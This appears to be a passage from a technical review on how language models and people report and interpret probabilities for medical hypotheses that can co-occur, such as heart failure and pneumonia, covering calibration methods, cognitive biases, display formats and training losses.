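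In one of those tests, which had no competing options, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues compared these probabilities with official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%. Across all ranges, the average ECE was 0.037 for models marketed as reasoning models, such as GPT-o3, and 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Reasoning may help with marginal probabilities, although this test covered just one kind of question.

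### Dividing by the confidence in alternatives

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* attributes some of this overconfidence to suggestibility. A model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, because putting either claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. In a test of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence over ten possible answers was higher on average when the model's main answer was wrong.

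The method, called DiNCo, uses this total to correct the confidence. The model generates alternatives to its answer and rates each one separately. If its confidence in the original claim is c₀ and its confidence in alternative i is cᵢ, the adjusted confidence is

c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢuᵢkᵢ).

The weight uᵢ is small if an alternative repeats another one, and kᵢ is small if the alternative doesn't contradict the original claim. A separate language classifier estimates both weights by classifying whether one statement implies or contradicts another. For Kang Ji-hwan, the two years contradict each other, so each confidence becomes 0.60 / 1.20 = 0.50. The divisor is always at least 1, so a low total doesn't raise the confidence. Finally, DiNCo averages the adjusted confidence with the agreement between repeated samples.

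On the trivia questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.240 with self-judgement, 0.171 with the adjusted confidence, and 0.097 with the full method. Without the two weights, dividing by overlapping or repeated alternatives raised the ECE to 0.358. On biographies written by Qwen3-8B, where many claims about a person can be true together, the full method generated alternatives to each claim separately and reduced the ECE from 0.433 to 0.076.

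The contradiction weight prevents confidences in hypotheses that can both be true from being normalised against each other. Pneumonia doesn't contradict heart failure, so its weight should be close to zero, and a confidence of 0.60 in heart failure stays at 0.60. Without the weight, it would drop to 0.545. But with a weight near zero, the confidence in pneumonia can't be used to correct overconfidence in heart failure.

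A better alternative would be that the patient does not have heart failure. If the advisor gives heart failure 0.90 and its absence 0.60, dividing the first number by the total gives 0.90 / 1.50 = 0.60. This result is right only if the advisor inflated both numbers by the same factor, which DiNCo assumes. The method also can't correct a model that gives too little confidence to both a claim and its negation, as Qwen3.8-27B often did in the consistency tests described earlier.

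The last step of DiNCo averages each answer's adjusted confidence with its agreement figure, so right answers again lower each other's scores. Suppose a model gives both headache drugs an adjusted confidence of 0.95. Averaging with the agreement figures of 0.60 and 0.30 gives ibuprofen 0.775 and acetaminophen 0.625, although both are right. For questions with several right answers, it would make more sense to use the adjusted confidence alone. The classifier must also recognise that two answers can both be right, as when two people share a Nobel Prize.

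DiNCo asks about the alternatives separately because a model that sees them together can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic. That limits what we can conclude from the earlier stock forecasts, where asking all the questions together nearly eliminated contradictions. On a set of difficult factual questions, asking GPT-4.1 to rate several candidates together gave an ECE of 0.338, better than self-judgement (0.547) but much worse than DiNCo (0.089). For Qwen3-8B on the trivia questions, rating candidates together was worse than self-judgement.

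### When a model writes several labels in a row

An advisor may also answer with a list, such as "heart failure, pneumonia". *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examines the token probabilities models produce as they write such lists. It tests Llama 3 models on several tasks in which more than one label can apply, including identifying which emotions, out of 11, a tweet expresses.

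At each step, the larger, instruction-tuned model usually assigned a probability near 1 to the label it was about to write and almost none to the others, including those it wrote later. On the tweets, the label ranked second at the first step did not come next in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, and in most of those cases it never appeared.

The probabilities at the first step are therefore a poor guide to the model's confidence in other labels. They also gave little sign of whether it would write another label or stop. For the breathless patient, a 0.98 probability of writing "heart failure" first would not mean a 0.98 chance that the patient has heart failure. The probability of writing "pneumonia" next would also depend on the model having written "heart failure".

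Sampling whole lists could give something closer to marginal probabilities. If an advisor's lists matched its beliefs about the patient, 60% would include heart failure, 50% pneumonia and 40% both. But an advisor that always wrote the most likely combination would name both conditions every time. The examples in the prompt also affect what a model lists, since Ma and colleagues found that the models wrote several labels more often when more of the examples had several labels.

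*Koa-decision* (2026) reads the probabilities of all labels in a single step instead of writing the labels in sequence. It trains the model to spread probability over every label that applies, but the probabilities still have to add up to 1. Suppose the training target is split equally between the conditions a patient has, and patients with neither heart failure nor pneumonia are labelled "none". The best output for the breathless patient would then be 0.40 for heart failure and 0.30 each for pneumonia and "none", the same numbers as in the hospital file with room for only one cause.

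### Asking about each label separately

Asking a model about each label separately means its probabilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, but they can still be inaccurate. Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities from several methods with the share of human annotators who chose each label. For texts labelled with seven emotions, they measured the error on each text by adding up the absolute differences across all the labels. Llama 3 70B's error averaged 1.32 when it was asked about one label at a time, almost the same as the 1.31 from treating every label it wrote as certain and every other label as impossible.

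Asking separately did avoid many confident mistakes, cutting a penalty based on the log score from 24.1 to 3.6. BERT, a much smaller model that Ma and colleagues trained on this task, did better on both measures, with a total error of 0.63 and a penalty of 2.7. Each text had fewer than four annotators on average, so the vote shares were only rough estimates of what people in general would say.

Henning and colleagues also compared language models with trained classifiers, using 5,000 articles from the news collection described earlier. The models first listed the topics that applied. Henning and colleagues then obtained a confidence for each listed topic, either from the probability of its first token or by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1. They repeated the test with similar, already labelled articles in the prompt. These are the label-wise ECEs, in percentage points:

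| Model and source of confidence | No examples | Similar articles shown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, token probability | 22.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, verbalised | 19.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, token probability | 24.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, verbalised | 28.3 | 9.8 |

The best-calibrated version of BERT, trained on about 20,000 labelled articles, had an ECE of 6.7. It also chose topics better, with an average F1 of 67.1 compared with 62.8 for the best language model. Another trained classifier took about 3 milliseconds per article, while the language models took around 30 seconds when the prompt included examples. A hospital with thousands of complete outcome records might therefore do better with a trained classifier. The language models were from 2024, so newer ones could have narrowed the gap.

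In this test, the language models gave confidences only for topics they had listed. An advisor questioned in the same way could report a 0.05 chance of a blood clot only if it had first listed the clot. It would also be rating its own answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the most overconfidence when models did that. The hospital can avoid both problems by asking about every condition on a fixed list and presenting each one as the user's suggestion.

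The wording of those questions needs testing too. Xia and colleagues compared five methods on nine language models and found that even well-calibrated methods could give different confidence when the prompt was reworded. With some of them, confidence barely changed when the answer did. In a simulation, a method that ignored the answer and reported only how easy the question was had an ECE of just 0.01. For any given patient, an advisor using such a method would give heart failure and pneumonia the same probability.

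Xia and colleagues test for this by checking whether answers with different meanings get different confidences. That check needs changing when several answers can be right, because two right answers, such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen, should both get a confidence near 1. A fairer version would replace a true hypothesis with a false one, such as a blood clot that a scan has ruled out, and check that the confidence falls.

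## How people read probabilities for explanations that can co-occur

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from an advisor's probabilities even when they are accurate. Someone who sees heart failure at 60% and pneumonia at 50% may treat them as competing explanations and assume that anything that makes one more likely makes the other less likely. Most of the relevant experiments study how people judge evidence, so applying their results to a printed list of probabilities requires some inference.

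### Evidence that supports two explanations at once

Suppose a blood test is always positive if a patient has either of two diseases, and is also positive in 10% of people with neither. The diseases are independent, and each affects 5% of patients. Among 100,000 patients, the results would be:

| What the patients have | Patients | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 250 | 250 |
| Only the first | 4,750 | 4,750 |
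| Only the second | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Neither | 90,250 | 9,025 |
| Total | 100,000 | 18,775 |

Of the 18,775 people who test positive, 5,000 (27%) have the first disease, and the same number have the second. A positive result therefore raises the probability of each disease from 5% to 27%, without making one more likely than the other.

Many people conclude that such a result supports neither disease. In *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado attribute this to a belief that evidence for one explanation must count against the other. The participants' conclusion would be correct if exactly one of the diseases had to be present. For example, if each disease started at 50%, a positive result would leave both at 50%, because that result was certain whichever disease was present.

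In this example, the result is informative mainly because a patient may have neither disease. If the two diseases could never occur together but 90% of patients still had neither, a positive result would raise the probability of each to 26%. A reader who forgets that a patient can have both will therefore still estimate the effect almost correctly here, but will miss it entirely if they forget that a patient can have neither.

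In the first of the three experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*, 49 people were given four scenarios. In one, a test for explosives had a 94% chance of being positive if Ann had handled explosives, and the same chance if she had handled a deck of cards, as she claimed. People who saw positive results recognised on only 40% of trials that the results supported the claim in question, and on about as many trials they said they couldn't tell. People who saw negative results were right more than 80% of the time, so the difficulty wasn't simply in understanding the tests.

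The second experiment, with 193 people, included a problem about an athlete whose positive drug test could have come from steroids or from a soy drink. Half of the participants were told that the athlete might have consumed neither, which improved their answers only slightly. Those who answered "cannot tell" were as confident as those who answered correctly, which suggests that they thought the evidence was irrelevant, rather than being unsure.

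In the third experiment, with 201 people, stating the test's false-positive rate made no meaningful difference. A statement about whether both explanations could be true helped a little. The Association for Psychological Science describes this statement as ruling out that both could be true, but that may be a mistake. Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2019), in *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection*, recall that the error persisted even when the experiments highlighted that the explanations were not mutually exclusive and exhaustive.

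In their own study of which evidence people choose to collect, they gave 178 people four cases, including a suspected brain tumour and a cyberattack, and asked which of two tests would best settle whether a particular explanation was true. One test could also be positive because of a second cause. People chose the test with one possible cause 54% of the time and the test with two 35% of the time.

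People who avoid the two-cause test can miss stronger evidence. In one version, the target explanation and the second cause each had a probability of 10%. The two-cause test was positive 90% of the time if either cause was present and 1% of the time if neither was. The single-cause test was positive 60% of the time if the target explanation was true and 40% of the time if it wasn't. A positive result on the two-cause test would raise the target's probability from 10% to about 50%, while one on the single-cause test would raise it only to 14%.

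When both causes had a probability of 50%, however, the second cause produced so many positive results that the single-cause test was nearly always the better choice, yet only 59% of people chose it. Pilditch and colleagues therefore found that people avoided tests with two possible causes and also responded too little to the numbers in general.

George and Madsen (2023), in *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision*, failed to reproduce the original result with 16 people, too few to count for much. They found the fallacy with new scenarios and 53 people. It persisted in a third experiment with 101 people when they added statements about how credible the sources were, although credibility significantly affected people's reasoning. Lagnado (2021), in *Competing Causes*, reports that legal experts make the same error.

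The starting probabilities also seem to matter. Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, told people that a light bulb turns on if at least one of two coins lands heads. Seeing the bulb on should raise the probability of heads for both coins. With fair coins, it rises from 50% to 67%, but only 6% of 51 people said that both probabilities increased. With coins that landed heads 20% and 10% of the time, 42.5% of 47 people said so. The running example's probabilities of 60% and 50% are closer to those of the fair coins, so its readers may be especially prone to this mistake.

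People also adjusted too little after learning how one coin landed. If the bulb is on and one coin landed tails, the other must have landed heads, but the two groups put the probability of heads at only 77% and 78% on average. A doctor who has ruled out heart failure may likewise raise the probability of other causes too little.

### Telling people that both can be true

An obvious remedy is to state that the explanations can occur together. *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?* (Shengelia and Lagnado, 2021) comes closest to testing this, using a case based on a real one in England. A child arrives at hospital bleeding from the mouth, and doctors suggest abuse or a rare blood disorder. Participants gave a separate probability for each as they learned about bruises (which either could explain), X-rays and a blood test.

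Their first experiment compared 127 people in three groups. One group read that both causes could be true, another read that both or neither could be true, and the third read neither statement. The wording made no detectable difference to the probabilities people gave. After learning about the bruises, people raised their probability for the blood disorder only from 27% to 28%.

The second experiment repeated the reminder before every judgement. The reminder began, "Note that it is possible that both causes are true". The 93 participants still gave the bruises too little weight, compared with a statistical model based on their own answers. But everyone saw the reminder, so the experiment can't show whether repeating it helped.

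Shengelia and Lagnado blame zero-sum thinking. People often give any evidence too little weight, which could also explain the small response to the bruises, but the response to the blood test is evidence against this. In the first experiment, a positive result raised the probability people gave the disorder from 16% to 95%, more than the model implied, and lowered the probability they gave abuse by too much. Some people may also have missed that abuse was a possible cause of the bruises. Only 53% said yes when asked in the second experiment whether abuse caused them, though some may have taken this as a question about what happened to this child.

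### Judging several explanations one at a time

When people judge exclusive possibilities separately, they often make the opposite mistake and let the total exceed 100%. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. A description has a certain amount of support in the reader's mind, and the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

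s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s is the support for each. Describing a possibility in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support.

Suppose four outcomes are mutually exclusive and each has a support of 1 when someone names it. If people judge one outcome at a time and lump the other three together as "anything else", with a support of only 2, each outcome gets a judged probability of 1 / (1 + 2) = 33%, and the four add up to 133%. With only two outcomes, there are no others to lump together, so each gets 50% and the total is 100%.

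Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a man who had just had a heart attack and asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about his survival, with each doctor judging one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
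| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

In Toronto, 149 medical students each estimated either the probability that the same man would survive his hospital stay or the probability that he would die during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People therefore give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has named, rather than simply overestimating the probability of whatever they are asked about.

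Doctors also gave diagnoses a higher total probability when they were listed separately than when "none of the above" covered them. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain, telling them that she had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%. Half saw gastroenteritis, one other diagnosis and "none of the above", which they gave 50% on average. The others saw the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

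An advisor's choice of which possibilities to name can also affect which tests doctors order, even if the advisor gives no probabilities. The researchers described a woman with fever, headache and a history of lupus to 148 students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students would have ordered a head scan. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% would have.

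Redelmeier and colleagues suggest breaking broad categories into specific possibilities and comparing diagnoses at a similar level of detail. An AI advisor would do this by naming a few examples beside "none of the listed conditions" and giving that entry its own probability. But the error doesn't always go in the same direction. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz identify conditions in which people's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes total less than 100%.

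The same habit appears when people revise their probabilities. Van Wallendael and Hastie (1990), in *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes*, gave 40 students a murder mystery and told them that exactly one suspect was guilty. Evidence against one suspect's guilt should have made the others more likely to be guilty. Yet when students changed their probabilities after a clue, they made no offsetting change to the other suspects almost half the time. In 35% of cases, they changed only the probability for the suspect the clue was about. Some students named a culprit they had given a 90% probability of guilt while giving another suspect 80% or 85%.

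This seems to contradict the zero-sum fallacy, but the number of explanations may account for the difference. Van Wallendael and Hastie cite earlier work in which people adjusted their probabilities more consistently when only two suspects remained. The medical students' total of 99% also came from a choice between two outcomes, and the zero-sum experiments each presented two explanations. If so, readers would be more likely to treat conditions as rivals when an advisor lists two than when the list has six. None of these studies tested that directly.

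*Category-based updating* (Zhao and Osherson, 2014) reports experiments in which people's probabilities for prominent categories stayed relatively stable after they learned that one outcome was impossible. Someone who thinks a criminal is probably male might stay almost as confident of that after ruling out one male suspect. Similarly, a doctor who thinks of a patient's problem as "something in the lungs" might rule out pneumonia and move most of its probability to a blood clot in the lungs.

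### The same number can feel more or less likely

The other entries on a list can affect how likely a given entry feels, even to someone who knows its probability. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, asked people to imagine holding 21 of 88 raffle tickets, which gives a 24% chance of winning. In one version, five other people held between 12 and 15 tickets each. In the other version, one of those five held 52.

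In one experiment, 96 people rated their chance of winning a raffle on a verbal scale from "impossible" to "certain", scored from 0 to 10. Their average rating was 6.1 when the other tickets were spread evenly among rivals and 5.3 when one rival held most of them. Another 96 people used a numerical scale, and their averages of 33% and 31% didn't differ significantly. Windschitl and Wells suggest that gut feelings depend heavily on a comparison with the strongest alternative. In further experiments, the spread of the alternatives also affected how worried people felt and what they chose to do.

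Pneumonia at 50% might therefore feel less likely beside heart failure at 60% than beside several conditions at 10% each. This is an extrapolation, because only one person could win the raffle, whereas these diagnoses can co-occur. The effect would matter when testing an AI advisor, because a reader might repeat the 50% correctly and still act as though it were lower.

Windschitl's *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* reports six experiments in which adding implausible alternatives often made the main possibility seem more likely. The effect appeared in verbal ratings and bets but not in numerical estimates, and was stronger under time pressure. In the Stanford study, by contrast, adding plausible diagnoses made gastroenteritis seem less likely. An advisor that adds ten diseases at 1% each may make its leading diagnosis more persuasive without changing its probability, particularly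 in a busy emergency department.

### The preference for a single cause

People also tend to prefer one cause to two. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain two symptoms in an imaginary alien. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. That could be reasonable if all three were equally rare, so Lombrozo told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease.

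In one version, 50 of the 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 268 had one of the other two diseases and 280 had the other. If those two were independent, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens would have both, so the pair was twice as likely as the single disease. Across all versions, the students' choices were consistent with treating the single disease as about four times as likely as the pair before considering the numbers. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third of the students still chose the single disease.

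The students had to calculate for themselves the chance of having both diseases. Most could have done so, since 69% correctly answered a separate problem of that kind. Lombrozo found that people could overcome the preference for a single cause when the probabilities clearly favoured two. Lombrozo also describes an earlier study by Lagnado, in which 20 computer science graduate students saw the probability of the pair directly and generally followed it. Each student saw several versions of the problem, which probably made the study's purpose obvious.

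The preference for simple explanations may be weaker for a patient with one main symptom. In a study of 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found that the preference was strongest when people had two separate effects to explain. It was modest when they had to explain one effect that two causes together were enough to produce. In another causal structure, people preferred the more complex explanation.

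In the running example, two thirds of the patients who have heart failure also have pneumonia, so a reader who settles on heart failure because it has the higher probability will miss the pneumonia in those patients.

### Ways to misread "heart failure 60%, pneumonia 50%"

These findings suggest several ways in which a reader could misinterpret the advisor's two marginals:

| Misreading | What the reader would conclude | What the advisor believes | Basis |
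|---|---|---|---|
| The total must be a mistake | The list is unreliable | The total of 110% is correct | Inferred |
| The numbers need rescaling | Heart failure 55%, pneumonia 45% | 60% and 50% | Inferred |
| The conditions are rivals | Confirming heart failure makes pneumonia less likely | Pneumonia rises to 67% | Measured for evidence, inferred for lists |
| The conditions are independent | Both 30%, at least one 80% | Both 40%, at least one 70% | Inferred |
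| "Either one" lies between the two numbers | At least one 55% | At least one 70% | Measured for other events, inferred for lists |

Participants in the experiments described above never had to say what a list like this meant, so we don't know how common each misreading would be.

A doctor who mistakes a total above 100% for an error could ignore a good forecast. Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% can also push a condition below the threshold for treatment. The medical students whose answers totalled 99% show that people can keep two probabilities within 100% without being told to. But those outcomes were mutually exclusive, so the answers don't show that people would also rescale probabilities for outcomes that can occur together.

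Treating the conditions as rivals causes the largest error once a test result arrives. Suppose a heart scan confirms heart failure. A doctor who thinks this explains the breathlessness may stop considering pneumonia, even though its probability has risen from 50% to 67%. Even a doctor who reasons correctly, but assumes the two causes are independent, would expect the probability of pneumonia to fall. The advisor therefore has to say that these conditions tend to occur together.

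It is less clear whether readers would multiply the two numbers. Most of Lombrozo's students knew how to calculate a joint probability, and nearly everyone in the fair-coin experiment recognised that the coins were independent. But when Lombrozo asked 20 students whether having one unfamiliar disease made a second more or less likely, they split evenly, so people may have no settled assumption about how diseases are linked.

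Averaging would produce the opposite error from multiplying. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which is impossible. These errors fitted averaging and didn't come from reading "or" as "one but not both". A doctor who averaged 60% and 50% would put the chance of at least one condition at 55%, and so the chance of neither at 45% instead of 30%, and might order more tests than necessary.

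### Recent studies of AI diagnosis lists

Some recent studies of medical AI use response formats that make it hard to express confidence in diagnoses that can co-occur. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of a conversational system for assessing everyday symptoms, asked clinicians to list five candidate diagnoses and choose a statement describing their confidence. The statements ranged from "the correct diagnosis" being unlikely to be on the list to it being the first entry. A clinician who believed that a patient had both heart failure and pneumonia could list both, but could not say how likely each was or whether they were confident in one or both.

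*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) compared lists of conditions from an AI system and from humans in a primary care clinic. A language model rewrote all the lists in the same style so that raters couldn't recognise who had written each one. This was a sensible way to blind the comparison, but the template had room only for condition names of one to ten words, so the ratings can't show how people respond to probabilities.

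*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an AI system with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics and concluded that they valued its explanations more than its predictions. Their diagnostic accuracy was 72.5% with the system and 62.5% without it, but with only eight clinicians, a difference that large could easily arise by chance. The five senior clinicians averaged 24 points higher with the system, and the only three junior ones averaged 13 points lower.

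If clinicians do rely more on explanations than on numbers, an advisor might prevent some misreadings by explaining how its hypotheses are related. For example, it could say that pneumonia can trigger heart failure, so finding one is a reason to look for the other. The study didn't test explanations of this kind.

### Wording and display

The experiments give some guidance on how to present overlapping probabilities, though they don't compare displays directly. A pie chart is a poor choice for the two marginals because its slices must add up to 100%, which would mean rescaling the numbers to 55% and 45%. It could show the four combinations correctly, but readers would have to add two slices to find the probability of heart failure.

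Separate bars, each on its own scale from 0% to 100%, show the marginal probabilities without rescaling them, and seem the better choice for a list of any length. However, they don't show how often the conditions occur together, and placing them side by side may still encourage readers to compare the conditions as competing explanations.

Natural frequencies, which describe numbers of people, can show the overlap in ordinary language:

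"Of 100 patients like this one, 60 have heart failure and 50 have pneumonia. Both counts include the 40 patients who have both conditions. Another 30 patients have neither."

*Support Theory* offers some indirect evidence for this format, since people's judgements of exclusive outcomes exceeded the correct total by less when they estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. But people don't always use the frequencies they are given. Shengelia and Lagnado told participants that 1 in 100 children admitted with this kind of bleeding had been abused, and kept that figure visible. Participants in the first experiment still gave abuse an average probability of 53% before seeing further evidence.

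There is only weak evidence that a general reminder that "both can be true" helps. It made no difference in Shengelia and Lagnado's comparison, and similar statements in the original zero-sum experiments had small effects at best. Giving a number for "both" looks more promising, because people in the single-cause experiments were more willing to accept two causes when the probabilities clearly favoured them. A number for "neither" covers the possibility that people overlooked in the zero-sum experiments. It makes sense to give the two numbers together, because few doctors will work one out from the other during a busy shift.

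Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning doctors to see the same patient with the marginals alone, the marginals with a reminder, or the frequencies above. They could then ask for the chance of at least one condition and the chance of pneumonia if a scan confirms heart failure. Doctors who saw only the marginals should say they don't have enough information to answer the second question. The researchers should also ask which treatments the doctors would start, since people's feelings and choices can change while their numerical answers stay the same. Detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% of doctors answering correctly would take about 100 doctors per format.

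## Training models to report a probability for each hypothesis

Developers can train a model to give better probabilities by adjusting it to reduce a penalty, called a loss, over many cases with known outcomes. The choice of loss determines which numbers the model learns to report. Some common losses lead to the marginals, while others lead to different numbers however much data the developers collect.

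### Separate outputs and outputs that share a total

A classifier, a model that assigns labels to cases, can output a separate number between 0 and 1 for each condition. The usual loss adds up the log scores of these yes-or-no forecasts. The expected total depends only on each condition's marginal probability, so the best outputs for the breathless patient are 0.60 for heart failure and 0.50 for pneumonia.

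Other classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the model's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This suits mutually exclusive labels. When a case has several true labels, popular tools such as fastText pick one at random and train the model as if it were the only one. Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2018), in *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification*, give the probability that such a model learns for label j:

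η′ⱼ = Σ_y [yⱼ / (y₁ + … + yₘ)] P(y).

Here y is a combination of true and false labels, yⱼ is 1 if label j is true in it and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers every combination with at least one true label. A combination with two true labels contributes half of its probability to each.

For the breathless patient, this gives 0.40 for heart failure and 0.30 for pneumonia, the same numbers as in the hospital file that allows only one cause per patient. If the developers exclude patients with neither condition from the training data, the model learns 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 and 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Neither pair matches the marginals or the normalised shares.

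With only two hypotheses, the more likely one still comes first, because the patients with both conditions add the same amount to each. With three, the order can change. In the example that Wydmuch and colleagues use, label 2 never occurs without label 1:

| Combination | Probability | Passed to label 1 | Passed to label 2 | Passed to label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
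| Labels 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Label 3 only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Learned probability | | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| True marginal | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The model ranks label 3 first, although it is the least likely of the three. An advisor that named only the top-ranked label would be right 40% of the time instead of 60%. Wydmuch and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct if the labels are independent given the details of the case. The risk of a wrong ranking is therefore greatest for conditions that usually occur with others.

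Using a separate output for each label takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of thousands of labels, so Wydmuch and colleagues recommend a probabilistic label tree. The root gives the probability that at least one label applies. Each branch below it gives the probability that it contains a true label, given that the branch above it does. Multiplying the probabilities along the path from the root to a label gives that label's marginal probability.

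For the breathless patient, the first output would be 0.70. The branches would be 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for heart failure and 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 for pneumonia. Multiplying each branch by the first output gives 0.60 and 0.50 again. The branches can add up to more than 1, which a softmax would prevent. The first output is also the set-level confidence, so the tree provides a probability for "none of these" without an additional output. In tests, the tree version of fastText did significantly better than the original.

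### Giving rare conditions more weight

Even with separate outputs, developers often change the loss because most labels are false in most cases. Henning and colleagues tested several of these changes on BERT with the news collection described earlier, this time using 781,261 articles for testing. The table gives the label-wise ECE for each loss in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Rare labels are those with fewer than 100 training articles. The last column gives the calculated output that minimises each loss when a patient has a 0.05 chance of a blood clot and 5% of all patients have one.

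| Loss | ECE, all labels | ECE, rare labels | Average F1 | Best output for a 0.05 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | 7.8 | 8.3 | 67.8 | 0.05 |
| True labels count double | 9.0 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 0.10 |
| True labels weighted by rarity | 14.8 | 20.4 | 67.2 | 0.37 |
| Extra copies of cases with rare labels | 9.4 | 11.8 | 68.7 | Depends on the copies |
| Focal loss | 5.4 | 6.3 | 68.7 | 0.25 |

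Weighting distorts probabilities as described earlier for the Brier score. If true labels have weight w, the best output for a probability p is wp / (wp + 1 − p). The rarity weight is N/(2n) + 1, where n of the N training cases have the label. For a clot that affects 5% of patients, the weight is 11. As a condition becomes rarer, the best output for a patient of average risk approaches one third, so it is nearly the same for a condition that affects one patient in a thousand as for one that affects one in a million. This probably explains why weighting did the most harm on rare labels.

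Copying cases has a similar effect, but each copy counts toward every hypothesis that is true of that case. For example, copying a patient with both a clot and heart failure adds a case of each.

Focal loss multiplies the log penalty by (1 − q)² if a label is true and by q² if it is false, where q is the model's output, so cases the model already gets right with confidence count for little. But focal loss is not proper. The output that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.54 for a belief of 0.60 and 0.25 for a belief of 0.05, so training with focal loss pulls probabilities towards 0.50.

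Focal loss probably helped because models like BERT are often overconfident, and its tendency to make models underconfident partly offset this. The size of the benefit is therefore hard to predict. On a smaller set of 2,315 articles that Henning and colleagues used during development, focal loss gave an ECE of 8.8 and the plain loss 8.9. But rare labels in that set had only four true cases each on average, so the larger test is more reliable. A hospital could reasonably try focal loss, but it would need to check the resulting probabilities for each condition.

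### What recalibration can repair

If developers know the weight w, they can recover the original probability from the model's output q as q / [q + w(1 − q)], which turns 0.37 back into 0.05. If they don't know the cause of the error, they can fit a curve that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies on cases kept out of training. This worked well for the top labels of the legal document model described earlier. Each condition with enough cases needs its own curve, since errors can cancel in pooled data.

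Recalibration can't restore information that the model's output no longer contains. Suppose a softmax classifier, trained on one randomly chosen label per case, gives heart failure 0.40 for two kinds of patient. The first kind is like the breathless patient, with a true marginal probability of 0.60. The second kind never has heart failure and pneumonia together, so the true marginal is 0.40. If both kinds are equally common, a recalibration curve changes 0.40 to 0.50 for everyone. The forecasts are now calibrated, but each one is wrong by 0.10. Separate yes-or-no outputs avoid this loss.

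### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

Language models that reason in writing usually learn through reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

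Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model writes after its answer,

reward = z − (q − z)².

If a model reports confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only if q = p, and the first is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the model must name one condition that the breathless patient has, and the probability is 0.60 for heart failure and 0.50 for pneumonia. Naming heart failure with a confidence of 0.60 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while naming pneumonia with a confidence of 0.50 gives 0.25. Naming heart failure with complete certainty gives 0.20.

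Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the needed paragraphs and on six other datasets:

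| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions. RLCR greatly improved calibration on these questions with little loss of accuracy, but an average error of 21 percentage points is still large. The second model is a form of recalibration, and its benefit also shrank on unfamiliar questions. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the HotpotQA error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

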